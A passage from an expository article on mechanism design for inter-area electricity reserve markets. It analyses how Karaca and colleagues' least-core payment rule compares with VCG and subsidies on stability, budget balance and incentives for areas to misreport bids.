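A rule of the VCG type can add to each area's payment any amount that depends only on the other area's bid. For the payments to sum to zero, the two added amounts must add up to the best total value in every case. Across the case where area 1 gains and area 2 loses nothing and the case where area 1 gains nothing and area 2 loses, the added amounts must total 1 + 0 = 1. The other two cases pair the same four amounts differently, but there they must total 0, so no rule of this type can make the payments sum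 to zero in every case.

Karaca and colleagues therefore give up exact truthfulness and choose payments in two steps:

1. Find the smallest ε, not below zero, for which some division of v(N) gives every coalition S at least v(S) − ε.
2. Among the divisions that achieve this ε, choose one that makes the largest excess of any area's payoff over its VCG payoff as small as possible.

All the values come from the bids. Each area pays its reported value for the plan minus the payoff the rule assigns it, so the payments sum to zero. Both steps are linear programs that can be solved by constraint generation. If the core is not empty, ε is zero and the payments are in the core.

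### Why nobody loses by taking part

The 2021 paper proves that a truthful area never loses by participating, although the least core only requires each area to receive at least −ε, which seems to allow an area to end up worse off than if it had stayed out. For this reason, *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019), by the same group, claimed only "approximate individual rationality".

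Suppose the rule gave area k a negative payoff of −t. Adding k to any coalition S without k would not lower the coalition's worth, so S and k together must receive at least v(S) − ε. Since k receives −t, S alone receives at least v(S) − ε + t, which is t more than the relaxed core requires.

The organiser could take a tiny amount from every other area and give it all to k. Coalitions without k would still have something to spare, and every smaller coalition that includes k would receive more. All of them would then satisfy a smaller ε, which contradicts the first step of the rule, so no payoff can be negative.

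The proof requires that an area alone is worth nothing and that adding an area never lowers a coalition's value. Both conditions hold here because a group can always leave a new member's lines at their default. They fail in some other markets. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) studies households and firms that share electricity through a company called an aggregator and may have to pay an admission fee.

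Suppose a community in their model has one consumer who wants one unit of energy and two producers who could each supply it. The trade is worth 10, and the consumer and producers each pay a fee of 3. Together they make 10 − 9 = 1, but they would make 4 without one of the producers. The smallest ε that makes the relaxed core non-empty is 2, and the least core charges each producer 1 for belonging to a community that doesn't need both of them. A designer who uses the rule in such a market would have to add the participation requirement separately.

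### Limits on what a false bid can gain

For a group S that coordinates its bids, the limit starts from what everybody else must receive. Under the least core, the others get at least v(N without S) − ε, so the reported payoff of S is at most

v(N) − v(N without S) + ε.

If the group's bids are false, its true payoff differs from this by the gap between its true and reported values for the chosen plan. Making that correction gives

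true payoff of S ≤ (S's true value for the plan) + (the others' reported value for the plan) − v(N without S) + ε.

The sum of the first two terms cannot exceed the best total value under S's true values and the others' bids. Subtracting v(N without S) from that best total gives the payoff the group would get under VCG if it bid truthfully as a single bidder. So a group that misreports gets at most ε more than that payoff.

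The ε in this argument depends on the false bids, which nobody can know in advance. Karaca and colleagues therefore replace it with ε̄ (epsilon-bar), an upper bound on ε over all the bids the rules allow. If ε̄ is zero, the core is never empty, and the guarantee becomes Day and Milgrom's limit on what a bidder can gain by bidding under several names.

For a single area i, the argument says that no bid can earn it more than mᵢ + ε̄, where mᵢ is its VCG payoff from a truthful bid. Subtracting what i receives when it is truthful gives

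largest gain from misreporting ≤ ε̄ + mᵢ − (i's payoff from a truthful bid).

This last result depends little on the least core. It holds for any payment rule that chooses the same plan as VCG and never sets anyone's payment more than ε̄ below the VCG payment for the same bids, even if the payments don't balance or are unrelated to stability. Under such a rule, i's payoff after a false bid is at most ε̄ above its VCG payoff for that bid. Because VCG is truthful, that VCG payoff is at most mᵢ, so i gets at most mᵢ + ε̄.

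The second step of the rule is supposed to make the largest of these limits as small as possible, but the published formula has the subtraction the wrong way round. An area's limit is high when its payoff is below its VCG payoff, whereas the formula minimises the largest excess over the VCG payoff. The earlier five-player game shows that this can matter. In its least core, players 1, 2 and 3 each receive 40, which is 10 more than under VCG, and players 4 and 5 can split the 20 from their own project in any way. Players 4 and 5 have VCG payoffs of 20 each, so neither can have an excess, and the largest excess is 10 however they split the money. The formula therefore allows a split of 20 and 0, which leaves player 5 with a limit of ε̄ + 20. An equal split would reduce the highest limit to ε̄ + 10.

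Reversing the difference solves the problem, and the threshold rule for exchanges already does this. It adjusts all the VCG payments by the same amount where it can. *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions* (2012) defines a participant's regret as its VCG discount minus its actual discount, and notes that, among rules that avoid a deficit, the threshold rule minimises the largest regret.

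### Three areas in a triangle

Karaca and colleagues test the rule on the earlier triangle of areas, using invented valuations. The three pairs of areas can gain 0.996, 0.822 and 0.758 euros, and all three areas together can gain 1.101 euros. The best plan sets aside 40% of the line between areas 1 and 2 and 20% of the line between areas 1 and 3.

The pairs' values add up to 0.373 more than twice the total gain. Spreading this excess equally over the three pairs gives an ε of 0.124. Each pair then receives exactly its value minus 0.124, which determines all three payoffs and leaves no choice for the second step. Each area gets its VCG payoff plus ε. Karaca and colleagues estimated ε̄ at 0.159 by drawing a million random sets of valuations.

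| Area | VCG payment | VCG payoff | Least-core payment | Least-core payoff | Limit on gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.154 | 0.343 | −0.278 | 0.468 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.279 | 0.139 | 0.404 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.230 | 0.034 |

For area 1, for example, the limit is 0.159 + 0.343 − 0.468 = 0.034. The limits are equal because each is ε̄ − ε.

Here the least core is better than VCG on both stability and the budget. Under VCG, the organiser keeps a surplus of 0.373, and each pair could gain that much by leaving. The least core returns the surplus to the areas, and no pair could gain more than 0.124 by leaving.

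Karaca and colleagues then suppose that areas 1 and 2 both submit five times their true valuations. Under VCG, their combined payoff rises from 0.622 to 1.679. This is more than the whole market can produce, so the organiser has to pay for it. Under the least-core rule, their combined payoff rises only from 0.872 to 0.996.

The paper attributes this smaller gain to the guarantee about groups, but that guarantee is too weak to explain it. If areas 1 and 2 were a single bidder under VCG, they would receive the entire gain of 1.101, because area 3 can make nothing alone. The guarantee adds 0.159 to that amount, so it limits them to 1.260. But any rule with balanced payments that never lets a truthful area 3 lose already limits them to 1.101. The guarantee is useful only when the areas outside the group could make a good deal among themselves.

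The test result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the inflated bids lead the organiser to choose the plan that areas 1 and 2 would have carried out on their own, which leaves area 3 with nothing. Areas 1 and 2 together gain 0.124, which equals their shortfall under the least core. Area 3 loses 0.230, so total value falls by 0.105.

This undermines the usual reason for tolerating a small ε, which is that leaving is costly. By staying and exaggerating, areas 1 and 2 collected what they would have gained by leaving, without having to set up their own market or persuade a regulator to allow it. They did need to coordinate, though, and to be confident about area 3's bid.

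### Bids that change epsilon

The limit of 0.034 depends on ε̄ being a true upper bound, and 0.159 is not one. Each area's valuation in the example has three coefficients. Two measure the gain from using each of its lines and were drawn at random from between 0 and 3. The third measures the loss from using both lines at once and was drawn at random from between −9 and 0.

If all three areas had coefficients of 2, 2 and −9, every pair could make 0.96, and all three together could make no more. The pairs' values would total 2.88, which is 0.96 more than twice the total gain, so ε would be a third of that excess, or 0.32. That is twice the estimate, even though these valuations are well within the range of the draws. The largest ε found in random draws is only a lower bound on ε̄, and finding an upper bound needs a proof or an exhaustive search.

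A single area can exploit the difference. Suppose areas 2 and 3 are truthful, but area 1 raises its coefficient for the line to area 3 from 1.120 to 2 and changes its coefficient for using both lines from −5.533 to −9. Areas 1 and 3 now appear able to make 1.033 together instead of 0.822. The best plan under these reports still sets aside 40% of the line between areas 1 and 2, but also sets aside 20% of the line between areas 2 and 3. Its total value is 1.100, almost the same as the original plan's.

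The lie raises ε from 0.124 to 0.195 and area 1's true payoff from 0.468 to 0.538. The gain of 0.070 is twice the supposed limit of 0.034. With an ε̄ of 0.32, the limit would be 0.196, which holds but is more than 40% of area 1's truthful payoff. The lie would also be hard to detect, because the chosen plan leaves the line between areas 1 and 3 unused and nobody finds out what area 1 would really have gained from it.

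A formula for three participants shows where the gain comes from. When the pairs determine ε, as they do here, the least core pays participant 1

[v({1,2,3}) + v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) − 2·v({2,3})] / 3.

Under the least core, if participant 1 can make one of its own pairs look more valuable without changing the total, its payoff rises by a third of the exaggeration. Under VCG, its payoff is v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3}), so exaggerating the value of its own pairs earns it nothing. Because the least core pays participants more when they have attractive alternatives, it gives them a reason to exaggerate those alternatives.

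In the example, area 3 also gains 0.070 from area 1's lie, because the lie makes their pair look better. Both gains come from area 2, whose payoff falls from 0.404 to 0.263.

An area would need to know a lot about the others' bids to find this lie in a single auction. But reserve markets run every day, and Karaca and colleagues expect the areas to adjust their bids over time with learning algorithms. They see this as a way for areas to make sure they are adequately paid, but it would also give areas many chances to discover which exaggerations work.

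False bids also weaken the stability the rule is meant to provide, because the organiser can calculate ε only from reported values. After area 1's lie, areas 2 and 3 could truly gain 0.195 by leaving together, compared with 0.124 when everyone was truthful. The fivefold bids make the core of the reported game non-empty, so ε is zero and the outcome appears perfectly stable. But no matter how areas 1 and 2 split their 0.996, one of them could leave with area 3, and that pair would truly gain at least 0.29.

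### Comparing VCG, the least core and a subsidy

The 90/120 game shows how the main remedies for an empty core affect incentives. Suppose the organiser calculates each coalition's value from the players' reports, and player 1 exaggerates so that players 1 and 2 seem able to make 99 together instead of 90. The plan for all three players and its value stay the same. The last column of the table involves this lie, while the other figures assume truthful reports.

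| Rule | Each player receives | Organiser's balance | Each pair is short by | Player 1 gains from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 30 | +30 | 30 | 0 |
| Least core | 40 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Smallest subsidy | 45 | −15 | 0 | 4.50 |

In this game, the subsidy provides more stability than the least core but gives players a stronger reason to exaggerate. Under the least core, the lie raises ε from 10 to 13, and players 1 and 2 receive 43 each while player 3 receives 34. Under the subsidy, players 1 and 2 receive 49.50 each, player 3 receives 40.50, and the organiser's cost rises from 15 to 19.50. Players 1 and 2 each gain half of any such exaggeration under the subsidy, partly at the organiser's expense, compared with a third under the least core.

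The guarantee for a single participant still applies to the subsidised rule. If the subsidy is Δ, the players have v(N) + Δ to share. Stability requires everyone other than i to receive at least v(N without i) between them, so i receives at most

v(N) + Δ − v(N without i) = mᵢ + Δ.

The rule therefore charges each player at least their VCG payment minus Δ. In the guarantee, ε̄ is replaced by Δ̄, the largest subsidy that any admissible bids could require. When the core is empty, the smallest stabilising subsidy is always larger than the least-core epsilon, so the subsidised rule allows a player's payoff to exceed their VCG payoff by more.

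How much protection this gives depends on which reports the organiser would accept. If the players could make each pair look as valuable as all three together, at 120, ε could reach 40 and the subsidy 60. One player could then gain at most 40 + 30 − 40 = 30 by lying under the least core, and at most 60 + 30 − 45 = 45 under the subsidy. These limits are equal or close to what the players receive when they are truthful. An organiser who can independently check what pairs could earn, for instance from past trades, could set much lower limits.

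Outside money can strengthen incentives. In the earlier sale between one owner and one buyer, the core is not empty and the gain is 2, but VCG would give each of them a payoff of 2. Any balanced rule gives them less in total than VCG does. A subsidy would bring their payoffs closer to the VCG level, and a subsidy of 2 would let the organiser give both their full VCG payoffs, making truthful bidding best.

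*Games and Meta-Games* (2015) finds the same pattern in a model of exchanges where VCG would run a deficit. The best strategy is to lower a bid by 0.2 when the rule has to withhold three quarters of the gain that VCG would give, and by 0.1 when it withholds only a quarter. In the 90/120 game, the players already receive more than their VCG payoffs, so paying them extra moves them further from VCG. A subsidy that makes a group stable can therefore give its members less reason to be truthful.

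### Least-core payments in practice

There appears to be no field trial of a least-core payment rule, and Karaca and colleagues' evidence is a single example with three areas. Later work on energy has mostly studied instead how to divide gains or costs that the organiser already knows. Bigi and colleagues derive formulas and estimates for the least-core epsilon in energy communities, and for how much the aggregator can receive. They calculate each coalition's value from its members' actual costs and benefits, and do not examine whether members would report these truthfully.

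*Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) compares six ways for electricity consumers to share the cost of imbalances between planned and actual use. These include VCG and the nucleolus, which always lies in the least core. Such a comparison can show which divisions are stable for given costs, but a division rule is a payment rule only if participants supply the figures and can change them.

European reserve markets have adopted another approach. *Methodology for harmonising processes for the allocation of cross-zonal capacity* (2025), from the EU energy regulators' agency ACER, sets common rules for allocating line capacity to reserves. Reserve suppliers submit bids, and all accepted bids in a zone receive the same market-clearing price. The price of using a line for reserves is the difference between the prices in the zones it connects.

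Under these rules, a network operator states how much reserve it needs but may not put a price on that need. The least-core rule would instead require operators to submit a value for every possible use of their lines. The European approach prevents the lies discussed above, since operators have no valuations to exaggerate. But it does not test whether some group of countries would do better alone, and suppliers may still have reasons to misstate their costs.

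Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have run a joint reserve market since February 2025. *Evaluation Report 2026* (2026), by the Latvian network operator AST, puts the cost of reserves at about €108.6 million over the nine months to June 2026. It estimates that if each country had bought its own reserves, they would have cost about €6.34 billion and a fifth of the demand would have gone unmet.

These figures give each country an overwhelming reason not to leave alone, but they do not show how much two countries could save without the third, which is what usually makes a core empty. The core is probably not empty here, because Estonia and Lithuania share no border. In Karaca and colleagues' model, the three countries therefore form a star with Latvia at the centre, and a star always has a nonempty core. The least-core rule would be needed for a network with loops, where several groups of countries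 have good alternatives that conflict. In those same networks, countries could gain by exaggerating what their alternatives are worth.
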